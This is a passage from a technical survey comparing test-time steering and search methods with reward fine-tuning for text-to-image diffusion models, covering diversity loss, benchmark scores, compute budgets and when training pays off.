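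### Why tuned models lose variety

Fine-tuning with a KL penalty has the same ideal solution, or target, as steering. Kim, Kim and Park attribute the loss of variety to how training approaches this target. Training minimises KL(trained model‖target), which is an average over the trained model's own images. This heavily penalises images that the target would rarely produce, but only slightly penalises leaving out some of the target's images. If the target has two equal clusters and the model produces only one, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. The reverse divergence, KL(target‖trained model), averages over the target's images and would be infinite.

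The initial weights also matter. In a two-dimensional test of networks with the target's score built into their design, one trained from random weights found every cluster, while a fine-tuned pretrained one missed some. This was probably because fine-tuning could at first learn only from samples the original model produced.

The loss of diversity also shows up in real images. *Towards Better Alignment* (2025) found that after 25,600 reward queries, diversity had fallen with DDPO and, to a lesser extent, with a newer method designed to improve on it.

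### Steering against older tuned models

Singhal and colleagues compared four steered particles with publicly available tuned models. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 model had been through DDPO training, with a vision-language model rewarding prompt fidelity, and the other two through Diffusion-DPO. The table shows GenEval scores:

| Model | Original, one image | Tuned, one image | Original, best-of-4 | Original, steered | Tuned, steered |
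|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.437 | 0.546 | 0.549 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.575 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.676 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by about 2 points on two models and not at all on the third, while steering raised it by 9 to 11 points. Steering with two particles was enough to beat the fine-tuned models. Steered Stable Diffusion 2.1, with less than a third of SDXL's parameters, scored 0.629 in 9.1 seconds, while fine-tuned SDXL scored 0.581 in 11.5 seconds.

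This comparison favours steering, because the tuned model made one image and the steered model chose the best of four. Even without steering, the best of four images from the untuned model beat the single image from each of the three tuned models, so most of the advantage comes from having more images. When both models use steering with four particles, the tuned one scores higher.

The tuned models that Singhal and colleagues used for comparison were also trained with an older method, Diffusion-DPO. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, *HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) measured an ImageReward of 0.11 for the original model, 0.32 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.69 after the newer DanceGRPO. The gain from DanceGRPO was nearly three times as large as the gain from Diffusion-DPO.

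### DAS against tuned models

Kim, Kim and Park compared DAS, the tempered form of SMC, with several fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the aesthetic score and then PickScore as the target. Most tuned models reached high target scores, but their images lacked variety and scored poorly on HPS v2 and ImageReward, which were not used in training. DAS matched or exceeded the tuned models on the target while keeping variety and the other two scores high. It used 16 particles and reward gradients, so each image took far more computation than one from a tuned model.

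Lee and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with 40 animal prompts and the aesthetic score as the reward. Diversity is the average perceptual distance between images:

| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

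DRaFT and DAS reached the same aesthetic score, but DRaFT's images became less varied and matched human preferences less well, while DAS lost no diversity and improved on ImageReward. Lee and colleagues took the DDPO and DRaFT results from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation, so these results aren't simply due to training for too long. DDPO's ImageReward score is uncertain because it varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.01.

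Xie and colleagues got a very different result when they tested DAS on Stable Diffusion 1.5. It lowered ImageReward from 0.11 to −0.45 and HPS v2, the reward it was meant to raise, from 0.250 to 0.239. The drop in HPS v2 probably means that the settings were unsuitable. Steering requires no training, but its settings still have to be tuned. Kim, Kim and Park advise matching the steering strength to the scale of the reward, and their own settings for the aesthetic score and PickScore differ by a factor of 100.

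### Newer tuned models on FLUX

Xie and colleagues also tested GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, again with HPS v2 as the reward. They measured the first three scores on prompts from Pick-a-Pic and diversity on 50 images per prompt from another set:

| Method on FLUX.1-dev | HPS v2 (reward) | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | Diversity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.307 | 1.02 | 0.265 | 0.538 | 15 |
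| Best-of-20 | 0.311 | 1.12 | 0.267 | – | 300 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 1.14 | 0.234 | 0.466 | 15 |
| MixGRPO | 0.346 | 1.24 | 0.250 | 0.390 | 15 |

The tuned models gained about ten times as much reward as best-of-20 and matched or beat it on ImageReward, a held-out metric, in a twentieth of the time. This reverses the result on the older models. But both tuned models lost CLIP similarity, while best-of-20 slightly improved it, which suggests that the tuned models' images fit the prompts less well. Many of their images also converged on a single style or even the same face.

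The 0.004 gain in HPS v2 from best-of-20 looks too small, since best-of-20 raised the score by 0.047 in the test of trajectory optimisation on Stable Diffusion 1.5 described earlier. FLUX's images vary less, but a tenfold difference is still surprising, so a stronger search might have narrowed the gap with fine-tuning. Three other test-time methods in the FLUX comparison and its Stable Diffusion counterpart took between two and eighteen minutes per image. Only one of them, a gradient method called DyMO, matched DanceGRPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it took 162 seconds per image, compared with 3 for DanceGRPO.

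### Steering a tuned model

Fine-tuning changes which images a model tends to make, and steering can still choose among them. In Singhal and colleagues' table, steering raised the score of fine-tuned SDXL from 0.581 to 0.676. Compared with a single image from the original model, fine-tuning alone added 0.024, steering alone added 0.092, and the two together added 0.118, about the sum of the separate gains.

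Two details weaken the result. The paper's text gives a score of 0.65 for SDXL with both tuning and steering, but its table gives 0.676. If 0.65 is correct, tuning added nothing to steering. Tuning also lowered steered SDXL's score on ImageReward, the reward used for steering, from 1.298 to 1.198, although it raised the HPS score.

Kim and colleagues applied LiDAR, the method based on preview samples, to a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model tuned with Diffusion-DPO:

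| Previews | GenEval, original | GenEval, tuned | ImageReward, original | ImageReward, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.426 | 0.446 | −0.001 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.172 | 0.268 |
| 9 | 0.453 | 0.468 | 0.211 | 0.296 |
| 50 | 0.478 | 0.489 | 0.384 | 0.445 |

The tuned model scored higher in every row, but its lead on GenEval shrank from 2.0 points without previews to 1.1 points with 50 previews. The smaller lead is about the size of the standard error. With three previews, the original model scored about the same on GenEval as the tuned model did without previews.

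Ma and colleagues searched over 32 starting noises per prompt with a fine-tuned SDXL. The search raised PickScore from 22.54 to 23.54, while fine-tuning alone had raised it from 22.39 to 22.54. PickScore was one of the three rewards used in the search, so some increase was certain. They didn't run the same search on the original SDXL, so their result shows that search still works after fine-tuning, but not that fine-tuning makes search more effective.

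Yeh and colleagues made that missing comparison on 20 prompts, reporting PickScore on a scale 100 times smaller. A single image scored 0.222 with SDXL and 0.226 with the tuned version. The best of 1,440 images scored 0.243 with SDXL and 0.246 with the tuned version, so the tuned model kept most of its lead even after a large search. If the scores were normally distributed, though, choosing the best of two or three images from untuned SDXL would raise PickScore about as much as tuning did.

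Combining steering with fine-tuning also works outside image generation. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), SMC with a learned guide did best on both tasks tested when it started from fine-tuned models. According to the paper, however, the tuned models often lose diversity, and steering can't restore it if the missing outputs have become too rare to sample.

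### When training pays for itself

If a tuned model and a steered one produced equally good images, the number of images at which training becomes the cheaper option would be

training GPU-hours × 3,600 / extra seconds of steering per image

In Singhal and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating an image with four steered particles took 5.7 seconds longer than generating one without steering. If fine-tuning takes 100 GPU-hours (360,000 seconds), steering adds up to the same GPU time after about 63,000 images (360,000 / 5.7). A popular service could generate that many in a day, while one artist might never do so.

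The answer changes enormously with the method. The LiDAR rows below assume that four images share a set of previews, and the last two rows use the training times for HyperAlign, a network that learns to imitate steering:

| Steering method | Extra seconds per image | Training, GPU-hours | Break-even, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four particles, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.7 | 100 | 63,000 |
| LiDAR, 50 previews, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.6 | 100 | 227,000 |
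| LiDAR, 3 previews, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.12 | 100 | 3.1 million |
| DyMO, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 157 | 8 | 183 |
| Best-of-20, FLUX.1-dev | 280 | 12 | 154 |

The 100 hours is a round number for illustration. Kim, Kim and Park trained their comparison models for 200 epochs with a batch size of 256. If each epoch generated one batch, they generated 51,200 images. This would take about 13 hours, not counting weight updates, at 0.9 seconds per image, the speed that Kim and colleagues measured for 50 steps on an A100.

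The biggest problem with this calculation is that it assumes equal quality. The tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.467 on GenEval and the steered one 0.546, so after 63,000 images the service would have saved computation but delivered worse images. The calculation also counts only the final, successful training run. AlignProp's images usually became unrecognisable by the end of training, even with a KL penalty, so Kim, Kim and Park had to go back to earlier checkpoints. Developers also have to get preference data, test settings that fail, and train again when the base model or the reward changes.

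The comparison also omits factors that favour steering or training, depending on the service. A developer can reserve steering for difficult prompts. If these make up a tenth of requests, the break-even point rises from 63,000 to 630,000 images. But GPU time doesn't account for how long users wait or the extra memory that gradient methods need.

### Training the search into a network

Some methods use training to avoid repeating a search for every image. HyperAlign trains a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. At each denoising step, it takes the prompt, the noise level and the current noisy image as input and produces a small adjustment to the diffusion model's weights. The adjustment is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which changes a large table of weights by adding the product of two thin tables. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, a rank-4 adapter needs 8,000 numbers instead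 of a million.

An ordinary tuned model uses the same weights for every prompt, while HyperAlign can respond to the image in progress, as gradient guidance does. It needs no backward pass once training is over. The training loss has two parts:

loss = −reward of the denoised estimate + denoising error on images that people preferred

The second part keeps the model close to real human choices. Removing it raised the HPS v2 score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.296 to 0.313 but lowered CLIP similarity from 0.285 to 0.250, below the original model's 0.275.

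On FLUX, HyperAlign took 20 seconds per image and scored 0.361 on HPS v2, 1.25 on ImageReward and 0.260 on CLIP similarity. It gained more reward than DanceGRPO and lost much less prompt fidelity. Its diversity was 0.497, higher than the two GRPO models' but lower than the original's 0.538. A faster version, which produces one adjustment at the start and keeps it, took 16 seconds and scored 0.353 on HPS v2, the same as DanceGRPO. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred HyperAlign to four other methods, but best-of-N wasn't among them.

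Lee and colleagues take a different approach with DAV, which alternates between searching and learning:

1. Search: at each denoising step, draw several candidates from the current model, guided by the reward gradient if there is one, and select among them with weights based on the estimated future reward.
2. Learn: change the model's weights to make the selected steps more probable, then search again with the improved model.

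The second step minimises −log p_θ(next x | current x) along the paths the search found. This corresponds to minimising the divergence that averages over images from the target distribution, so it penalises the model for leaving out any kind of image the search found.

On animal prompts, DAV reached an aesthetic score of 8.04 in ordinary sampling, higher than DRaFT or DAS, with an ImageReward of 0.95. Its diversity of 0.53 was better than DRaFT's but well below that of DAS. A KL penalty raised diversity to 0.58 but reduced the aesthetic score to 6.99. Running the search again on the trained model raised the aesthetic score from 8.04 to 9.18 without reducing diversity, although ImageReward fell to 0.91.

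When Lee and colleagues kept training on paths found with the original model instead of repeating the search, the aesthetic score did not rise. DAV therefore has to run a test-time search throughout training, and they name the computation this takes as its main limitation.

Two other fine-tuning methods borrow from steering. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* trains a model to reduce the variance of its SMC weights. If the model sampled from the target distribution, every particle would have the same weight and resampling would be unnecessary. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* trains with an estimate of future reward and uses consistency models to make that estimate more accurate. It reports higher target rewards than earlier fine-tuning methods while preserving diversity.

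### Choosing by use

Steering suits rewards that change because, as Oh and colleagues point out, fine-tuning requires retraining for every new objective. Kim, Kim and Park tested this with a mixture of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. With DAS, a user can adjust the balance between the two by changing one number. The usual shortcut for tuned models is to train one for each reward and average their weights, but this gave worse combinations of the two scores than DAS did. A model trained directly on an equal mixture also did worse than DAS.

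The problem is harder when the reward must be learned along the way. Kim, Kim and Park allowed only 1,024 queries to a hidden aesthetic score and compared DAS with SEIKO, which fine-tunes the model after each batch of queries. With the same type of learned reward, the two reached similar aesthetic scores, 6.77 for DAS and 6.88 for SEIKO. On ImageReward, which neither method had used, DAS scored 1.25 and SEIKO −0.31.

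If a model's weights are closed and users can reach it only through a company's website, they can't fine-tune it unless the company offers that service. They also can't resample partial images or follow reward gradients, because those methods need access to the denoising process. They can still use best-of-N, which needs only finished images and their own reward model.

Fine-tuning is better when the volume is high and the reward is stable, especially with the newer methods. It also suits applications where users expect a quick answer, because a tuned model takes no longer to run than the original. Best-of-N can shorten the wait by generating its candidates on several GPUs at once, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. A service can also combine the two approaches by tuning its model for the preferences most users share and steering only when an image fails a check, such as when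 it lacks a yellow bird that the prompt asked for.

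## How much the compute buys, and how best to spend it

Whether steering is worthwhile, and which method to use, depends on how much improvement each method gives for a given amount of computation. Researchers measure computation in different ways, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods.

### What a function evaluation leaves out

| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
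|---|---|---|
| Function evaluations | Passes through the diffusion network | Size of the network, decoding, reward scoring, gradients |
| Reward calls | How often the reward model scores an image | How long each score takes |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations, so large and small networks are comparable | Moving data, idle hardware |
| Seconds | Everything that happens on one machine | How the method would run on other hardware |
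| Peak memory | The most GPU memory needed at once | How long the method needs it |

Counting function evaluations works well for comparing methods that use the reward model equally often, but it can mislead when they don't. Suppose an image takes 50 denoising steps. Best-of-20 and a stepwise search with 20 candidates per step both use 1,000 function evaluations, but best-of-20 scores 20 finished images while the stepwise search scores 1,000 partial ones. If decoding and scoring an image takes half as long as a denoising step, best-of-20 takes the time of 1,010 steps and the stepwise search takes the time of 1,500. With a large vision-language model as the reward, one score might take as long as five steps, which raises the totals to 1,100 and 6,000.

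In *Flash-BoN*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found that whether best-of-N or breadth-first search did better depended on whether they measured compute in function evaluations or in time. They made images with the smallest Wan 2.1 model (1.3 billion parameters) and scored them with vision-language models. At high numbers of function evaluations, breadth-first search did slightly better. With equal time, best-of-N did better, because breadth-first search spent much of its time scoring partial images.

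They then gave each method up to 300 seconds per prompt on an H200 GPU, including the time for scoring and moving data. The table shows the score on GenAI-Bench, a test of prompt fidelity, averaged over all time budgets up to that limit:

| Method | Wan 2.1, 1.3B | Wan 2.1, 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order search | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Depth-first search | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
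| Best-of-N | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Best-of-N beat all three older searches on every model. Besides scoring time, another reason may be that searches on FLUX.1-dev need an SDE to branch, which can lower image quality. In a test by Yu and colleagues, even 105 stochastic steps gave lower HPS scores than 35 deterministic steps.

### More denoising steps

The improvement from adding denoising steps usually flattens after a few dozen, as Ma and colleagues note. In tests by Kim and colleagues, SDXL scored 0.510 on GenEval with 50 steps, 0.545 with 100 and 0.559 with 250. Going from 100 to 250 steps took two and a half times as much computation, and the gain in score could be due to chance.

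Choosing between images helps much more than adding denoising steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning* (Guimarães and Perona, 2026), best-of-4 with ImageReward raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.529 to 0.629. Even LiDAR with 16 one-step previews improved 50-step SDXL more than 200 additional steps did.

### Dropping poor candidates early

Progressive Seed Pruning, the method that Guimarães and Perona propose, starts more images than it can afford to finish and drops the worst on a fixed schedule. With a budget equal to four full images, it works as follows:

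1. Start with eight random noises and run the first quarter of the steps.
2. Score the denoised estimates with ImageReward and keep the best four.
3. Run the second quarter and keep the best two.
4. Finish both and return the one with the higher score.

The steps add up to the equivalent of 8 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × ½ = 4 full images. The method never copies a partial image, so it needs no fresh noise and works with a deterministic sampler.

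In the table, "people" is the share of images that most of three annotators judged to match the prompt. All methods except the single image had a budget of four full images:

| Model | Method | ImageReward | GenEval | People | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One image | −0.159 | 0.434 | 0.431 | – |
| | Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 0.594 | 2.7 |
| | SMC, four particles | 0.640 | 0.531 | 0.569 | – |
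| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 0.827 | 0.574 | 0.624 | 3.0 |
| SDXL | One image | 0.431 | 0.529 | 0.531 | – |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 0.682 | 12.5 |
| | SMC, four particles | 1.189 | 0.627 | 0.676 | – |
| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 1.224 | 0.645 | 0.713 | 13.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | One image | 1.045 | 0.713 | 0.787 | – |
| | Best-of-4 | 1.336 | 0.747 | 0.831 | 36.0 |
| | SMC, four particles | 1.294 | 0.742 | 0.837 | – |
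| | Progressive Seed Pruning | 1.380 | 0.747 | 0.841 | 37.6 |

Pruning received the highest human rating on all three models, but its lead over best-of-4 was only 1 to 3 points. Each human rating covers 553 images and has a standard error of about 2 points, so none of these differences is convincing by itself. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, pruning and best-of-4 had the same GenEval score.

The results also inform the disagreement about SMC with four particles, because they show that weak settings can't fully explain its poor results with so few. Guimarães and Perona used the settings that Singhal and colleagues recommend, including λ = 10 and widely spaced resampling, and SMC still scored slightly below best-of-4 on GenEval for every model.

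Pruning can't do better than finishing all eight candidates and keeping the best. If the rewards were normally distributed, the table's ImageReward scores would mean that pruning achieved between two fifths and just over half of the gain from going from best-of-4 to best-of-8. Pruning took 5 to 13 percent longer than best-of-4, whereas best-of-8 took nearly twice as long. Memory use can increase more than running time, because all eight candidates are in progress at the start. On SDXL, peak memory use rose from 8.3 to 13.3 GiB.

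Starting with even more noises would require dropping some of them earlier, when the scores are less reliable. Guimarães and Perona tried many other schedules with the same budget and found little or no improvement. Because the sampler was deterministic, they could save the intermediate scores once and simulate every schedule without regenerating the images. They expect pruning to help less with fine detail, which appears only after the method has dropped most candidates.

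### Teaching the reward model to read unfinished images

The accuracy of the early scores limits how well early pruning works. DOG-Trim, which Yu and colleagues called TTSnap in an earlier version, combines pruning with reward models retrained on partly denoised images. It scores the candidates after each 20% of the denoising steps and keeps the better half. A candidate uses on average 39% of the computation for a full image, so the computation for six full images is enough to start about 15 candidates.

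Retraining made the early rankings more accurate. After 7 of 35 steps on FLUX.1-dev, the original reward model put about 63 percent of image pairs in the same order as their final scores, and the retrained one about 70 percent. After 14 steps, the figures were 76 and 82 percent. (These percentages come from Kendall's rank correlation, which Yu and colleagues report.)

DOG-Trim also makes the candidates more varied. In the first steps, it finds features that are nearly the same in two images and pushes them apart. Pushing too hard lowers the average quality.

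With ImageReward as the reward and a budget of six full images, a random image scored 0.99 on average, best-of-6 scored 1.39 and DOG-Trim scored 1.68. DOG-Trim's gain over a random image was about 1.8 times that of best-of-6 on ImageReward, 1.6 times on HPS and 1.1 times on PickScore. Each score was the same reward that the search maximised, not a held-out metric.

On a validation set, pruning with the original reward model gave an ImageReward score of 1.58, compared with 1.53 for the best existing method. Retraining the reward model raised the score to 1.82, and adding the variety mechanism raised it only to 1.84. For HPS, the variety mechanism helped more than retraining did. The 1.82 is surprisingly high because pruning alone can't beat finishing every candidate and keeping the best, which would give roughly 1.67 with about 15 candidates if the scores were normally distributed. Either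 the scores are far from normal or something besides better pruning raised them.

Yu and colleagues warn that the method is less suitable for large vision-language reward models, because it scores so many partial images. They also say test-time methods help less on models already trained on human preferences.

### Rough drafts from the same model

Flash-BoN, from Rawal and colleagues, reduces the work per candidate. It makes rough drafts by stopping early, skipping some of the network's layers, and predicting some layers' outputs from their values at recent steps. A search on 120 prompts, done once per model, finds the fastest combination of these shortcuts whose drafts still resemble the full images. For each prompt, Flash-BoN picks the best draft and runs the remaining steps from its saved latent with the full network.

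Choosing among many drafts is harder than making them. When a vision-language model rated drafts from 1 to 10, more than 80 percent of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30 percent had at least 20 drafts sharing the top score. Flash-BoN therefore uses the ratings only to discard half of the drafts. It then compares drafts with similar ranks in pairs, discards half of those left, and compares every remaining pair. For 100 drafts, this takes 475 calls to the vision-language model, while comparing every pair from the start would take 4,950.

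Over the 300 seconds, Flash-BoN's average score on GenAI-Bench was 8 points higher than best-of-N's on the two larger models, but only 1 point higher on the smallest, which already generates full images quickly. On that model, the improvement was largest for prompts about spatial relations and comparisons, and smaller for counting and attributes, which are harder to judge in a rough draft.

### Ranking noises with a distilled model

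A search could also try 64 noises on a fast, distilled version of the model, then use the full model only for the most promising ones. *ProxySearch* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested whether noises rank in the same order on both versions. The test used 32 noises for each of 100 prompts and three pairs of models, based on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and SDXL.

The noise rankings from the fast and full versions of the model agreed fairly well on simple image properties, with a rank correlation of up to 0.80 for brightness. For ImageReward, CLIP and the aesthetic score, the correlation was never above 0.12. The two versions turn the same noise into different pictures, so a noise that produces a yellow bird in the fast version may not produce one in the full version. Using four steps in the fast version didn't solve this on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5.

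With a correlation of 0.12 and normally distributed rewards, using the fast model to choose the best of 64 starting noises would make the full model's image only 0.28 standard deviations better than average. Generating two full images and keeping the better one gives an improvement of 0.56. Reusing the starting noise of the best preview, the untested alternative to LiDAR's guidance, may therefore help little, at least when the previews come from a distilled model. Ye and colleagues did search successfully with a 4-step version of SDXL, so whether this helps may depend on how closely the fast model imitates the original.

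ProxySearch uses the fast model only to rank noises by the brightness and contrast of the images they produce, which it does well. The user specifies a target brightness and contrast along with the prompt. The fast model makes a one-step image from each of 64 noises, and the full model then makes images from the 8 noises whose one-step images came closest to the target. The reward model picks the best of the full model's images.

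On FLUX.1-dev, ProxySearch reduced the average distance from the brightness and contrast target by 21 to 23 percent compared with best-of-8. It didn't detectably change the reward used for selection. For example, when the GenEval checker picked the images, the GenEval score was 82.5 percent with ProxySearch and 81.6 percent with best-of-8. The 64 fast images added 16 percent to the number of function evaluations but 24 percent to the time, because each one also needs decoding.

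Kim and Lee asked which image better matched both the prompt and the requested look, and people chose ProxySearch over best-of-8 in 71.7 percent of 600 comparisons. The figure was only 48.1 percent when the requested look was bright and high-contrast. ProxySearch can therefore control an image's look with little extra computation, but it isn't a way to get higher preference scores with less computation.

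### Dividing a budget among the steps

A stepwise search also has to decide how many candidates to try at each step. Sundaresha, Haridas and colleagues (2025), in *Verifier Threshold*, argue that existing ways of dividing computation among steps are greedy and often ineffective. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, derive a rule for it. When the steps are small, the expected gain from trying K candidates at one step is approximately

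sensitivity of the step × expected best of K draws from a standard normal distribution

The sensitivity at a step is large when the sampler adds a lot of fresh noise there and the reward changes steeply with that noise. The best plan is to give each additional candidate to the step where it would increase the reward most.

Suppose one step has a sensitivity of 3, another has a sensitivity of 1, and we have eight candidates to divide between them. Trying four at each step gives an expected gain of 4.12. Trying six at the more sensitive step and two at the other gives 4.37, which is only 6 percent more because each additional candidate at a step helps less than the one before. The advantage of the uneven split grows when the sensitivities differ more.

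A sampler passes each step once, so it must allocate compute to that step before it knows how useful later steps will be. Cao and colleagues prove that for any rule that adapts during generation, there is a case where the loss relative to perfect foresight grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their algorithm, GAINS, therefore measures average sensitivity in trial runs and uses it to plan the allocation. During generation it makes only small changes to that plan, such as stopping early at a step where the scores barely vary and have stopped improving.

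The ε-greedy search of Ramesh and Mardani uses the same number of rounds at every step. GAINS reached similar scores with 20 to 50 percent fewer function evaluations. On Stable Diffusion, GAINS reached a brightness of 0.725 with 400 rounds, while the ε-greedy search reached 0.709 with 500. Each round tries four candidates, so 400 rounds take 1,600 function evaluations, as many as generating 32 ordinary images of 50 steps each. On a flow model, where the useful steps were about equally sensitive, the scores rose by only 0.001 to 0.004.

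These tests used only brightness and file size as rewards. The results show that dividing a compute budget unevenly can help a stepwise search. They don't show whether it improves preference or prompt fidelity, or whether the search would beat best-of-N on either.

### A small model with search or a large one without

Search can also compensate for a smaller model. In tests by Guimarães and Perona, people judged 62 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pruning correct, compared with 53 percent of single SDXL images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pruning took 3.0 seconds, and a single SDXL image takes about 3 to 4 seconds, judging from their times for four and eight images.

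The same comparison with the next larger pair of models gives the opposite result. SDXL with pruning took 13.7 seconds, and people judged 71 percent of its images correct. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large takes about 9 seconds to generate a single image, and people judged 79 percent of its images correct. SDXL with pruning had the higher ImageReward score (1.22 compared with 1.05), so comparing the models by the reward used in the search would have favoured the smaller one. Choosing among a weak model's images can't help if none of them shows what the prompt asked for.

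Rawal and colleagues found that the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 with Flash-BoN needed 300 seconds to match what the 14-billion-parameter version reached in 120 to 150 seconds. The larger model was therefore faster, but the smaller one may still be the practical choice when the larger one doesn't fit in memory.

### More candidates or more revision

All these methods choose among images or partial images. Another option is to revise a finished image. A verifier identifies what is wrong, and then either an editing model changes it or the generator makes a new image from new instructions. If the prompt asks for a motorcycle and a yellow bird, and only the bird is missing, an editing model may be able to add it without starting over.

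A simple calculation suggests that editing images is useful when prompts have many details. Suppose a model gets each detail right 85 percent of the time, independently of the others. With three details, 61 percent of images are fully correct, and at least one of four images is fully correct 98 percent of the time. With ten details, these figures fall to 20 and 58 percent. But the average ten-detail image has only one or two mistakes, so a reliable editor could correct it in a few rounds.

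*How Should We Scale Visual Generation at Test Time?* (Pathak, 2026) compares more denoising steps, parallel sampling, building an image in stages, repeated revision, and combinations of these. It reports that parallel sampling remains competitive on simpler prompts and when a service has to produce many images. Revision becomes more useful as prompts contain more objects, numbers and relations. Building an image in stages doesn't consistently help, because early choices about layout, scale and field of view can limit later edits.

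At fixed budgets, combinations often gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. The best one paired Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-step model, with Inkling 2 Mini. It followed prompts better than GPT-Image-2.6 (flare) on two benchmarks, GenEval 2 and T2I-CoReBench. On T2I-CoReBench, it also matched Nano Banana 2 and Pro at a lower cost per prompt.

Zhuo (2025) also reports, in *From Reflection to Perfection*, that repeated revision did significantly better than searching over noise with the same budget, particularly on challenging prompts. *UniT* (2026) finds that sequential reasoning uses computation more efficiently than parallel sampling in models that both understand and generate images. *UniT* trains its model on examples of sequential reasoning, so the result may not apply to an ordinary image generator.

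Prompt revision can work well with rough drafts. Rawal and colleagues tested a method that critiques each image and rewrites the prompt. Critiquing drafts and making a full image only at the end left time for more rounds, which raised the method's average score over the time budget from 0.46 to 0.62.

According to Pathak, the main limit on revision is how reliable the verifier and editor are. If the verifier overlooks the missing bird, the editor gets no instruction to add it, and an editor that does add the bird may spoil the motorcycle. Best-of-N also depends on its verifier, but it can't damage an image that was already right. In a small trial on Qwen-Image, Pathak also tested a system that chooses a strategy for each prompt. It kept much of the benefit of the fixed combinations while using less compute on average.
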